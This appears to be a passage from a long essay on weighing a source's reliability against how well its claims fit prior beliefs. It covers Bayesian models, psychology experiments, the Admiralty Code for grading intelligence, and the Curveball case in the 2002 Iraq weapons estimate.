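Bovens and Hartmann's model of an unreliable instrument also applies to human sources. In the model, ρ is the probability that the source is reliable, and so always right. An unreliable source affirms the claim with probability a, whether or not the claim is true. The claim's prior probability, h, reflects how well it fits the listener's other beliefs.

A source that affirms the claim is either reliable and right, which has a probability of ρh, or unreliable and affirming it anyway, which has a probability of (1 − ρ)a. So

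probability of the report = ρh + (1 − ρ)a

If the source is reliable, the claim is certainly true. If the source is unreliable, the report carries no information, and the claim is still true with probability h. Bayes' rule then gives two results:

new probability of the claim = (ρh + (1 − ρ)ah) / (ρh + (1 − ρ)a)

new probability that the source is reliable = ρh / (ρh + (1 − ρ)a)

With ρ and a both at 0.5, the results are:

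| Prior of the claim | Claim after the report | Source reliable after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

When a source reports an unlikely claim, the claim becomes more probable and the source less credible. The claim's poor fit with existing beliefs should lower the source's credibility, because a source that affirms unlikely things is more often guessing than telling the truth.

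A surprising claim does not necessarily lower trust in its source. Trust falls only when h, the probability that a reliable source would affirm the claim, is below a, the probability that an unreliable source would. Suppose a stranger names the town where a meeting took place. If the town had a prior probability of 0.1, then h is 0.1. If a stranger inventing the answer would pick at random from a hundred towns, then a is 0.01. The stranger's credibility therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.91.

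### When the same surprise counts twice

The two results are connected. If r is the new probability that the source is reliable, then

new probability of the claim = r + (1 − r)h

For the unlikely claim, the probability is 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.1 = 0.25. A listener who remembers both r and h can later revise their belief in the claim correctly, by setting r to 1 if the source turns out to be reliable and to 0 if it was guessing.

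The listener can also reach 0.25 by multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the report, which is 3 when ρ and a are 0.5. This ratio uses the trust the listener had before the report. Someone who first lowers their trust to 0.17 and then weighs the same report with that figure gets a ratio of only 1.4 and a probability of 0.13. This double counts the claim's poor fit, which lowers the result once through the low prior and again through the reduced trust. With the likely claim, the same mistake raises the result from 0.96 to 0.98.

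The revised trust is the right figure to use for the source's next claim. If that claim is on an unrelated subject and has a prior of 0.5, its probability rises to 0.58 when the source has just made the unlikely claim and to 0.82 when it has just made the likely one. Without any earlier claim, it would have risen to 0.75.

People also can't test a source against a prior belief that came from that source, as with the demon who sent both the thoughts and the newspapers. The same problem arises on a large scale for Knowledge-Based Trust, a system that scores websites by the facts they state.

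### Do people revise both?

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people revise both their belief in a claim and their view of its source. In one experiment, 99 people read claims on six topics and rated how convincing each was from 0 to 10. They then imagined hearing the same claim from a particular person and rated it again. For example, Michael, who was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, recommended either plenty of drinks or valium for a severe cough. Each participant saw only one combination of expected or unexpected claims and good or poor sources. In a companion experiment, 131 people rated each person's reliability before and after learning what that person had claimed.

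Both of these samples came largely from mailing lists at Lund University in Sweden. The researchers then repeated each experiment with 79 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. The average changes in rating were:

| | Lund sample | Mechanical Turk sample |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim, good source | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Belief in the claim, poor source | −0.72 | −1.73 |
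| Trust in the source, expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Trust in the source, unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

People in both the Lund and Mechanical Turk samples trusted a source more after it made an expected claim. After an unexpected claim, trust clearly fell only in the Lund sample. The fall of 0.20 in the Mechanical Turk sample is inconclusive, because plausible values run from a fall of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22. One possible reason for the difference is that the "unexpected" claims surprised the Mechanical Turk participants less. When no source was given, participants in the belief experiments rated these claims 2.96 on average in the Lund sample and 4.31 in the Mechanical Turk sample, and the model predicts a smaller loss of trust when a claim is closer to the middle of the scale.

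A third experiment, with 416 people, never mentioned reliability. Participants imagined overhearing Michael recommend a cough remedy and then say that a new medicine, Fluentem, could prevent heart attacks and strokes. They rated only the second claim. Those who had first heard an expected claim rated it 0.64 points higher than those who had first heard an unexpected one. A group that had heard no first claim rated it 0.09 points lower than the expected-claim group and 0.56 points higher than the unexpected-claim group, though the researchers found the 0.56 gap too uncertain to count as a definite effect. The model shows the same asymmetry in the example above, where an unlikely first claim lowered belief in the next one by 0.17 and a likely first claim raised it by only 0.07.

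In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the worst source is a guesser, whose report does not change belief in the claim. Olsson and Angere's model also allows a source to be wrong more often than right, so that its report counts against the claim. Collins and colleagues call this anti-reliability, and they take the fall in belief after a poor source's report as evidence for it.

At least part of the fall has a simpler explanation. Each claim had no named source when participants first read it, so some of them may have trusted it because they assumed the researchers had written it. Learning that it came from a drug addict would remove that trust, even if they considered the addict's word worthless rather than evidence that the claim was false. The poor sources in Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015), an earlier conference version of the work, include a five-year-old with a toy weather station. It is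 hard to see why such a child would be wrong about the temperature more often than someone guessing.

People can also judge a source by what they already know. Participants in *Whom to trust?* (2023) learned a set of facts, then judged the credibility of other sources by how well the sources' answers matched the facts the participants remembered. As with Norman's diary, this is a sound use of fit because the memories did not come from the sources being judged.

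### Two routes to persuasion

Research on persuasion has mostly treated source and content as alternatives. In the elaboration likelihood model, developed by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, people can change their minds by thinking about the arguments (the central route) or by relying on surface cues such as the speaker's expertise (the peripheral route). In a 1981 experiment, persuasion depended on the source when the issue mattered little to participants, and on the quality of the arguments when it mattered a lot. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (2020) cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in which a credible source changed attitudes by 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations more than a non-credible one right after the message.

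Later versions of the theory give the source more roles. For example, an attractive person advertising a beauty product can be evidence for the product. But the theory usually adds the contributions of source and content, and it explains little about how content could change trust in the source. Participants who read made-up stories about Michael had no stake in them, so by this theory they should have relied on surface cues. Instead they used what Michael said to decide how much to trust him. A defender of the two routes could answer that noticing an odd claim takes very little thought, so oddness may be a surface cue.

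Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, offer a Bayesian alternative. Textbooks on reasoning have traditionally listed appeals to authority as fallacies, on the principle that an argument should stand on its own. In the Bayesian account, an authority's word is evidence, and its strength depends on how reliable the authority is. Hahn and colleagues average over the two possibilities for the source:

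P(report | claim) = ρ × P(report | claim, reliable) + (1 − ρ) × P(report | claim, unreliable)

They do the same for the case where the claim is false, then divide one result by the other to combine source and content into a single likelihood ratio.

A listener needs only that ratio to update their belief in the claim, but later revisions require more information. Suppose a perfectly reliable laboratory reports a positive result from a test that comes out positive for 75% of true claims and 25% of false ones. A second laboratory, with ρ and a both at 0.5, reports a positive result from a test that is never wrong. Both reports have a likelihood ratio of 3, so either one raises the probability of a claim from 0.5 to 0.75. If an inspector then confirms that each laboratory is reliable, the probability stays at 0.75 for the first laboratory's claim and rises to 1 for the second's.

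Averaging also limits how far a doubtful source can raise belief in a claim. If ρ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, even conclusive evidence from the source can raise belief from 0.5 to at most 0.8.

Hahn and colleagues tested whether people combine source and content in this way. They gave 97 school students short dialogues in which, for instance, Dave says a drug is safe because one experiment, or fifty, found no side effects. Dave had read this in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from "excitingnews@wowee.com". The students rated how convinced Dave's listener should be. Their ratings for fifty experiments reported in *Science* were higher than the sum of the separate effects of evidence and source would predict.

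In a second experiment, 120 undergraduates rated how strongly they believed that an energy drink called FIZZ would give them energy, before and after reading one of three arguments for it. The argument came from either a consumer watchdog or the same kind of email. The source made a clear difference only for the medium-strength argument, which relied on testimonials from athletes. Strong evidence, such as laboratory statistics, was persuasive even when it came from the email, and the weakest argument was not very persuasive from either source.

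These results are evidence against simple addition, but they test the Bayesian account only loosely. Hahn and colleagues point out that the benefit of a better source can be larger or smaller for strong evidence than for weak evidence, depending on how convincing the argument already is, so a wide range of results would have fitted the account. Whether two effects add up also depends on the scale, and a rating from 0 to 10 is not a probability. In both experiments, the source passed on evidence, whereas Michael's word about valium was itself the evidence, so his case is closer to a pure appeal to authority.

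### How learned reliability can divide people

Two people who reason correctly from the same reports can come to trust different sources. Suppose Ann gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.1. Each gives two commentators a 0.5 probability of being reliable, where a reliable commentator is always right and an unreliable one answers at random. The first commentator affirms the claim and the second denies it. The two reports cancel, so Ann and Ben keep their credences in the claim. But Ann's trust in the first commentator rises to 0.6 and her trust in the second falls to 0.07, while Ben's trust in the first falls to 0.07 and his trust in the second rises to 0.6.

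The commentators then disagree about a new question. Ann and Ben both start by giving the first commentator's answer a probability of 0.5. After hearing both commentators, Ann raises it to 0.77 and Ben lowers it to 0.23. They now disagree despite starting with the same opinion, and neither has found out whether either commentator was ever right.

Collins and colleagues stress that people seldom learn that a speaker was definitely wrong but constantly hear unexpected opinions, so distrust based on content alone can spread much further than distrust based on a record of errors. If Ben came to regard the first commentator as anti-reliable, that commentator's reports would push him toward the opposite view. In computer simulations, groups that use Olsson and Angere's model typically polarize.

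Ann and Ben would agree about the commentators if they could both check the original claim. If they learned that it was true, each would trust the first commentator at 0.67 and the other not at all, whatever they had believed before.

### When several sources share one origin

Further reports can restore the trust that a surprising one has cost. With a prior of 0.3 and ρ and a at 0.5, the model gives these figures for independent sources who all affirm the claim:

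| Reports so far | Claim | First source reliable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| One | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Two | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Three | 0.92 | 0.61 |

Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, found the same pattern in people. They asked 100 participants to imagine three economists, one after another, saying they were certain that the UK stock market would crash within six months. Before the first forecast, participants put the chance of a crash at 32% on average, although the text gave a historical figure of 5%. Their trust in the first economist fell after that forecast, then rose as the others agreed, even though the first economist had said nothing new. By the end they trusted all three about equally.

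Participants then learned that the economists had all studied at the same school and followed the same theories. Belief in the crash and trust in the economists both fell, and fell further if the school had a bad reputation. In a second experiment with another 100 people, the materials did not describe the school as good or bad. Belief and trust fell among participants who read that the experts had attended the same school, but not clearly among those who read that they had attended different schools. For the crash, however, the direct comparison of the two groups' trust was inconclusive, so the evidence is weaker than the separate results suggest.

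In these experiments, participants read a sentence about the shared background just before they gave their ratings. People may do worse when they have to apply such a fact themselves. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025), in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, analysed the answers of 465 people who played an insurance investigator looking into a warehouse fire. A fire expert, Eric, reports arson. Of two other available experts, Robert has read Eric's report and Jimmy has not. Most participants wanted to see Jimmy's report, but Robert's report changed their belief in arson about as much as Jimmy's did. Madsen and colleagues say that a 2019 study by Yousif, Aboody and Keil found a similar gap between noticing that sources are dependent and allowing for it.

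The design may have hidden some of the effect, since everyone read both reports and had to imagine not having seen Robert's. Treating the two experts alike is also partly correct. If they are equally accurate but Robert copies Eric half the time, Robert's agreement with Eric should count for less than Jimmy's, as with the neighbours at the bridge. But if they disagree with Eric, both reports carry the same weight, because Robert cannot have copied a report he contradicts.

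### The sleeper effect

People can use a source's credibility correctly when they hear a claim and still lose track of it later. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and other psychologists studied the effect of an army propaganda film on American soldiers. Some of the soldiers' opinions had changed more nine weeks after the film than five days after it. The psychologists called this the sleeper effect, and suggested that soldiers who had distrusted the film's makers had forgotten where the message came from.

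Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested the idea on Yale students. Each student read four articles, on antihistamine drugs, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. The same text appeared under a trusted name for some students and a distrusted one for others. An article on submarines, for instance, came from either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students considered trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% did. The main results come from 61 students who attended all three sessions. They show the share of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position, minus the share in which a student moved away:

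| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Change over the next four weeks | −10.7 points | +7.4 points |
| After four weeks | 12.3% | 14.0% |

The trusted source's advantage had disappeared. The students had learned about as much from either source, answering 84% of factual questions correctly after reading a trusted source and 82% after a distrusted one.

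Forgetting the source does not fully explain the result. Four weeks later, 55% of the students who had disagreed with a distrusted source could still name it. Hovland and Weiss proposed that students no longer connected the source with the content, so a student asked about submarines remembered the arguments without thinking of *Pravda*. If so, a reminder of the source should bring the distrust back. In a 1953 experiment by Herbert Kelman and Hovland, agreement with a distrusted source fell by 0.21 standard deviations among people reminded of the source and rose by 0.11 among those who were not. Both changes are small enough to be chance.

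Later researchers often failed to find the effect, and a review in 1973 advised giving up on it. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 sets of data from 24 reports. Agreement with messages from distrusted sources, or with other reasons for doubt attached, rose by 0.08 standard deviations on average. It rose just as much among people who had received no message, so on average the distrusted messages did not become more persuasive. Agreement with messages that came with a reason for trust fell by about 0.21. The typical result is therefore a *relative* sleeper effect, in which the gap between trusted and distrusted messages narrows mainly because agreement with the trusted ones falls.

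Belief in a distrusted message rose only when the arguments were persuasive and the reason for doubt was strong enough to cancel them at first. The effect was stronger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learned the reason for doubt after the message instead of before it.

More recent work has found the same fading in everyday settings. In *Source memory for advertisements* (2020), people rated product statements as much less credible when a label identified them as advertising, but the label made far less difference at a later test. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) applies the idea to warnings on fake news. A reader who has seen a story marked "disputed" may believe it when a friend later sends it without the mark.

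*The continued influence effect and situation models* suggests that order matters because readers who know about the source beforehand build its credibility into their understanding of the story, while readers who find out afterwards store its credibility separately, with a link to the story that weakens over time.

Forgetting where a belief came from can lead a reader astray whether they stored the belief already adjusted for the source or stored the adjustment separately. Suppose an article would raise a claim from 0.5 to 0.8 if its author were careful, and would leave it at 0.5 if the author were unreliable. A reader who knows from the start that the author is unreliable remembers the claim at 0.5. If the byline turns out to be wrong and the real author was careful, the reader should move to 0.8, but someone who remembers only the 0.5 won't know there is an article to reconsider. A reader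 who learns only at the end that the author is unreliable may remember the arguments at 0.8, with a separate note to ignore them. If the reader forgets the note, they will believe the claim at 0.8 and have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

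## The Admiralty Code for grading intelligence reports

An organisation can help its readers keep track of a doubtful source by noting the doubt on the report. Intelligence services have done this since the Second World War, when the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed a grading scheme now known as the Admiralty Code or the NATO System. Ewen Montagu, a wartime naval intelligence officer, credited it to the division's director, John Godfrey, according to *Intelligence source and information reliability*, an online encyclopedia entry. Each report gets a letter from A to F for its source and a number from 1 to 6 for its content, and officers are supposed to judge the two independently.

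The code calls the letter "reliability" and the number "credibility", so its "credibility" describes the report, not the source. The letter measures source credibility, and the number mostly measures coherence, because the officer compares the report with what the service already knows.

### The wording of the grades

*STANAG 2511*, a NATO standard for intelligence reports dated January 2003, bases the letter on the source's record:

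| Letter | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | A tried and trusted source |
| B | Usually reliable | Successful in the past, but open to some doubt in a particular case |
| C | Fairly reliable | Used occasionally, and deserving some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | Unreliable more often than not |
| E | Unreliable | Has proved to deserve no confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Not used before |

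The number depends on other reports and on the known habits of the target, which is whoever the service is watching:

| Number | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Certainly comes from a different source than the existing information |
| 2 | Probably true | May not be independent, but earlier reports are numerous and good enough to make it likely |
| 3 | Possibly true | Too little confirmation for a higher grade, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
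| 4 | Doubtful | Tends to conflict with earlier reports or known behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | Contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts strongly with known behaviour |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | Nothing known to compare it with |

A probably true report from a usually reliable source is graded B2. If the service cannot judge whether a report from the same source is true, the grade is B6.

A report can also get a high grade on one scale and a low grade on the other. Suppose an agent with an excellent record says that a division has moved to the border, while all the earlier reports place it in its barracks. That report is A5. Either the agent is wrong for once or the earlier reports are out of date, and a reader who sees the grade knows to find out which. Suppose instead that a known fabricator says a bridge is down, and an aerial photograph shows it down. That report is E1. It is very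 likely true, but the fabricator's word alone would not have been a good reason to believe it.

The wording varies between services. The US Army's field manual FM 2-22.3, which the encyclopedia entry reproduces, gives a D to a source who is significantly doubted but has provided valid information in the past. Under the NATO wording, a D source has been unreliable more often than not. A source graded D under the Army's wording may therefore be better than one graded D under NATO's.

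### Where the definitions mix source and report

An officer can't grade a report 1 from the report alone, but has to find out who told whom to establish that it comes from a different source than the existing information. The requirement is reasonable, since a second neighbour who only repeated the first gave the traveller no new information. Still, a 1 differs from a 2 mainly in the sources, although the number is supposed to describe the report.

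The NATO definition of a 1 requires a different source, but not a reliable one. If two sources are only guessing and happen to tell the same story, their agreement doesn't make the story more probable, yet their reports meet the wording for a 1. The American manual is somewhat stricter, since a report graded 1 should also be logical and consistent with other relevant information.

A grade of 5, "improbable", raises a similar difficulty. Suppose an unreliable source says the road is open and an excellent source then says it is closed. The second report contradicts previously reported information, so by the wording it gets a 5. If the excellent source had spoken first, the unreliable source's report would have received the 5. An officer who wants the grade to reflect the evidence rather than the order in which the reports arrived has to consider who made the earlier report.

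The letter grade also depends on fit, because officers judge a source by whether its past reports were true, and they often learn this from other reports. This is legitimate, as it was when Norman checked his diary against the newspaper. But an officer who lowers an agent from A to C because today's report contradicts the others, and also marks the report 5, has counted one contradiction twice. The rule that officers should judge the two grades separately protects against this mistake.

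### F and 6 are not low grades

An F means that the service has no record of the source, who may be excellent or worthless. A 6 means that the service has nothing to compare the report with. Both are easy to misread because they come after the worst grades on their scales. For example, sorting reports by letter would place a promising new agent below a proven liar.

Nikooroo gave no rule for scoring a belief in the graph when its source has not been assessed, and the two grades solve this problem. Norman's first thought about the President would be graded F6, meaning that neither the reliability of the source nor the truth of the claim can be judged. This describes his position better than any pair of numbers between 0 and 1.

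US Army officers misread the letter F, treating an unknown source much as they would a bad one. In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) asked them to imagine that a computer fault had lost the number from a graded report, and to estimate the number from the letter. Most expected some connection between the two. For a report graded F, their answers, scaled to sum to 1, gave a chance of 0.27 that the number was 6, 0.21 that it was 5 and 0.19 that it was 4, falling to 0.09 for a 1.

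### How far the grades move together

In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace studied the short reports that units sent in during a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had grades. Of the grades that officers assigned, 87% were A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6, in which the letter and the number hold the same place on their scales. 74% of all the grades were B2.

The two grades should be somewhat related even when officers judge them independently, as the rule requires, because good sources should supply more true reports than bad ones. But it's hard to explain a match in 87% of cases this way. The number depends on what other reports exist, so good sources should often produce reports graded 3 or 6. It's more likely that many officers chose one grade and copied it. In a 1978 study by Miron, Patten and Halpin, officers seemed to use the letter as a guide to the number but not the reverse,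 which suggests that they copied the letter.

Baker and Mace also gave grading exercises to officers on an intelligence course. The letters the officers assigned differed from the school's answers about one time in seven, and the numbers differed about half the time. A flow chart of simple questions to guide officers to the right grade made no difference. The number is evidently harder to assign, which would explain why officers rely on the letter.

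### What 37 captains made of the code

Samet worked for the Army's research institute for the behavioural sciences, and used the older Army term "accuracy" for the number. The participants were 37 Army captains who had nearly finished a course for military intelligence officers. They did most of the tasks twice, two weeks apart. Samet excluded another 12 officers because some of their answers were incoherent.

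In the task with the missing grade, ten of the 37 officers took the manual's rule literally, treating the letter and the number as unrelated and giving each of the six possible grades an equal chance. The other 27 expected the grades to match, so they thought a C source was most likely to have produced a 3.

In another task, the captains knew that the enemy would attack one of two camps. One report named camp X and another named camp Y, and the reports otherwise differed only in their grades. In each pair, one report had the better letter and the other had the better number. Across 100 pairs, the captains sided with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Only one captain preferred the better letter in most pairs in both sessions.

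Samet then asked how likely an attack was, given a report of it with each combination of grades from A1 to E5. Some of the average answers were:

| | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| E | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

The captains thought an E1 report about twice as likely to be true as an A5. On average, a number one grade worse lowered their estimate by 0.15 and a letter one grade worse lowered it by 0.07, so the number counted for about twice as much.

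The captains broadly agreed on the order of the combinations but disagreed about the probabilities. When they saw one grade by itself, some took "fairly reliable" to mean a probability of 0.4 and others 0.8, and their readings of "possibly true" had the same spread. A commander may therefore understand "possibly true" quite differently from the officer who wrote it.

The averages also raise the question of what a reader should do with two grades. If the number is a final verdict that already takes the source into account, the reader should ignore the letter. If the two grades are separate evidence, the reader should combine them. The captains' estimates for single grades make it possible to compare these readings. On average they gave 0.86 for an A alone and 0.18 for an E, and 0.93 for a 1 alone, 0.79 for a 2 and 0.21 for a 5. They gave 0.73 for a B. Suppose that an attack starts at a probability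 of 0.5, so that a reader who treats the grades as separate evidence can multiply their odds:

| Grade | Number alone | Both grades as separate evidence | Captains' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| B2 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| E1 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The captains' average for B2 is close to the value given by the number alone, their average for E1 is close to the combined figure, and their average for A5 falls between the two. A different starting probability would not make the combined reading fit all three, because a change that made it fit A5 and B2 would make it miss E1. Individual captains may each have followed one reading consistently, which the averages would not show. But the definitions don't specify which reading is right, so it isn't surprising that trained officers as a group don't follow a single rule.

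Individual officers were inconsistent too. Samet compared captains' choices between the two camps with the probabilities the same captains had assigned to the grades. In about a third of cases the choice did not match the probabilities, because the captain had either given both reports the same probability or chosen the report with the lower one.

At the end, 35 of the 37 said they would choose the number if they could know only one grade. Twenty-four said they could not judge the two grades independently, and 21 wanted to replace the two scales with one.

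### Seventy-four analysts and 175 members of the public

Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu repeated part of this work with small groups of intelligence analysts in 2023, and found no sign that the analysts gave the number more weight than the letter. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) then published a larger test in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*. They recruited 74 analysts for one experiment, 52 Canadian and 22 British, and 175 people from Canada and the United States for the other, most of whom had never seen the scales.

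Each participant saw six combinations of grades, without any accompanying reports. Everyone saw A1, A5, E1 and E5. Half also saw A3 and C1, and the other half saw C5 and E3. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy a piece of information with those grades would be, and how likely they would be to use it.

A better letter and a better number each raised the ratings on all four questions, among analysts and the public alike. A better number helped more when the source was good than when it was bad. The important comparisons were those in which one grade was better and the other equally worse:

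| Question | Analysts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | E1 slightly above A5; no clear difference in the other two pairs | No clear difference |
| Informativeness | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Likelihood of use | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Trustworthiness | Better letter ahead in all three pairs | Better letter ahead in two of three pairs |

The analysts' preference for E1 on accuracy was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the 0.37 gap between Samet's averages for E1 and A5. People also gave more weight to the source when the question used the word "trustworthy", even though it asked about the information.

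Kelly and colleagues suggest that the results differ from those of 1975 because Samet's captains were judging a plausible report of an attack. The labels may also have played a part. Samet's number scale was called "accuracy", which makes it the obvious guide to whether a report is accurate. Its top grade was "confirmed by other sources", but the 2025 materials follow NATO's 2016 doctrine and call it "completely credible". The new label doesn't mention other sources, so it sounds more like an opinion and less like a fact about the evidence.

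The researchers also tested how consistently people use the code by asking three of the four questions twice. The 2023 study had found that analysts repeated their ratings more closely when the grades agreed, as in A1 and E5, than when they conflicted, as in A5 and E1. That would be an argument against giving readers two grades, but the 2023 measure tended to show less error for ratings near the ends of the scale, where A1 and E5 usually fall. Kelly and colleagues used a measure that slightly penalizes extreme ratings, and found that analysts were most consistent for partly conflicting grades such as A3 and least consistent for matching ones. Members of the public were more consistent with partial conflict than with full conflict, and showed no other clear difference.

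The new measure could bias the result because it more heavily penalizes the ratings that matching grades tend to produce. C3 allows a fairer comparison because its two grades match but its ratings fall near the middle of the scale, as those of A5 and E1 do. In the 2023 data, the error was 0.16 for C3, 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1. Only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant, and the sample size was under 60. Conflict between the grades may make readers slightly less consistent, but the evidence is weak.

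Participants in these experiments rated letters and numbers, so the results show how people interpret the code but can't show which interpretation leads to better forecasts. None of the experiments measured whether the grades help anyone reach the truth.

### One probability, or two grades

Samet concluded that the Army should replace the two grades with a single probability that the report is true. Officers would base it on the source, confirming and conflicting reports, and the situation. A statement such as "the probability that camp X will be attacked tomorrow is .70" leaves little room for different interpretations, means the same in every language, and can be used directly by computers. Samet warned that officers might not be able to produce accurate probabilities. If they were accurate, 70% of the reports rated 0.7 would turn out to be true. Training and feedback might help.

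Irwin and Mandel have recently made a similar case. They would have analysts express a report's accuracy as a probability, and they have drawn up a list of questions for analysts to ask about the information instead of going straight to a grade. They also suggest combining judgements from many people. A result from Kelly and colleagues supports this emphasis on accuracy. Among both analysts and the public, and for every combination of grades examined, accuracy ratings predicted whether someone would use the information, while ratings of trustworthiness and informativeness did so only in some cases.

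Other reformers keep two dimensions. Icard proposes nine categories, which combine three kinds of source (honest, imprecise or dishonest) with three kinds of content (true, indeterminate or false). These categories separate a mistake from a lie, whereas the Admiralty Code can give an E both to a source who errs in good faith and to one who deceives. But the second dimension is now truth itself, so an officer must settle whether a report is true before choosing a category. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) gives a formal procedure that starts with the credibility of the report and then adjusts it by the reliability of the source. This matches the weight that Samet's captains gave to the number. But the procedure would count the source twice if the officer had already let the letter influence the number.

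Two grades can be combined safely if they are defined to fit Bayes' rule. The number would be the probability of the claim given all the evidence except the new report, and the letter would be the likelihood ratio of a report from that source. Grades 3 to 5 already come close to this, because the officer compares the report with what was known before it arrived. Samet also suggested keeping a separate record for each kind of information a regular source provides, which would suit a neighbour whose reports are more reliable on roads than on shops.

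The best reason to grade the source separately comes from the captains' own figures. On average they gave an A3 report a probability of 0.74 and an E1 report 0.75, which would be almost indistinguishable on a single scale. If the service discovered that the excellent source behind the A3 report had been inventing things, the report would become an E3 and its probability would drop to 0.40. The E1 report would not change, because nobody was relying on its source. If the service instead discovered that the second source behind the E1 report had merely copied the first, that report would lose its confirmation and become an E3, while the A3 report would stay at 0.74. In either case, the two probabilities alone would not show which one to lower.

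Samet meant the single figure for communication and wanted the service to keep a running estimate of each source's reliability alongside it, partly to help decide which sources to use. The dispute is therefore mostly about what the reader of a report should see. A reader who sees a reliability letter can at least ask how it was assigned, and a failure to check the source was central to the 2002 US estimate of Iraq's biological weapons.

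Neither arrangement shows which reports depend on which sources. A grade of A3 does not identify the report's source, and a grade of E1 does not identify the source that confirmed the report. A service that learns one of its agents was lying can regrade that agent's reports if it has kept a list of them. But it must also find every report from other people that was graded 1 because the agent agreed with it, and the grades don't show which reports those are.

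## Curveball and the 2002 estimate of Iraq's biological weapons

In October 2002, less than six months before the invasion of Iraq, the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a document that sets out their joint view. In it, they told policymakers with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Their confidence depended largely on one man, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no stocks of biological weapons and no mobile laboratories for making them.

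The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compared the 2002 estimate with the intelligence reports it relied on, and the Silberman-Robb Commission (2005) investigated the agencies' errors for the President. Neither inquiry found that political pressure had caused the errors. Both accepted that some suspicion of Iraq was reasonable, because it had hidden large weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War and deceived United Nations inspectors afterwards.

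### What Curveball reported

Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer who wanted asylum. The inquiries don't name the foreign service that questioned him, but Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, citing the Los Angeles Times, identifies it as Germany's Federal Intelligence Service. The foreign service passed its notes to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency that handled human sources. It would not let Americans question Curveball and claimed he refused to speak to them.

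Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent out almost 100 reports from Curveball. He described seven plants for making biological agents, mounted on trucks and rail cars, and said one had begun production in 1997. He also claimed to have been present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers.

In December 2000, the agencies wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had made biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By September 2002, George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, was telling senators "we know" that Iraq could make them in mobile units. The October estimate stated that Iraq "has" biological weapons, while earlier estimates had said only that it could have them. A State Department analyst told the Senate committee that without Curveball, the agencies could honestly have said little more than that Iraq had a motive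 for a mobile programme and was trying to buy suitable parts.

### What the agencies knew about the source

Under the Admiralty Code, Curveball began as an F, a source whose reliability could not yet be judged. According to the Silberman-Robb Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, Defense HUMINT did not try to assess his reliability. Its officials regarded the service as a "conduit" and thought that a source was validated if analysts found his information credible. On this view, a source's reliability is the same thing as how well his reports fit with other information.

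The commission rejected the idea that a source's story can establish his credibility. Analysts can judge whether the story is consistent, technically plausible, and something a person in his claimed position could know, but they can't tell from it whether he really held that position, why he is talking, or whether a hostile intelligence service controls him.

Several people raised doubts about Curveball himself:

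- In May 2000, a Defense Department officer working with the CIA met him for a medical evaluation, intended to show whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The result was inconclusive. Curveball had a bad hangover, and he spoke excellent English although his handlers had said he spoke none. No other American intelligence official met him before the war.
- In early 2001, his handlers reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him.
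- In April 2002, a second foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.
- In the autumn of 2002, according to a CIA division chief, a representative of the handling service said over lunch that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. The representative warned that his service would deny this in public.

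The early warnings suggested that Curveball was unstable more than that he was lying, as the commission acknowledged, and an unstable man can tell the truth. Both foreign services also continued to support his reporting officially. The warnings would not have justified a firm E rating, but they were good reasons not to move him up from F.

### How fit replaced a check of the source

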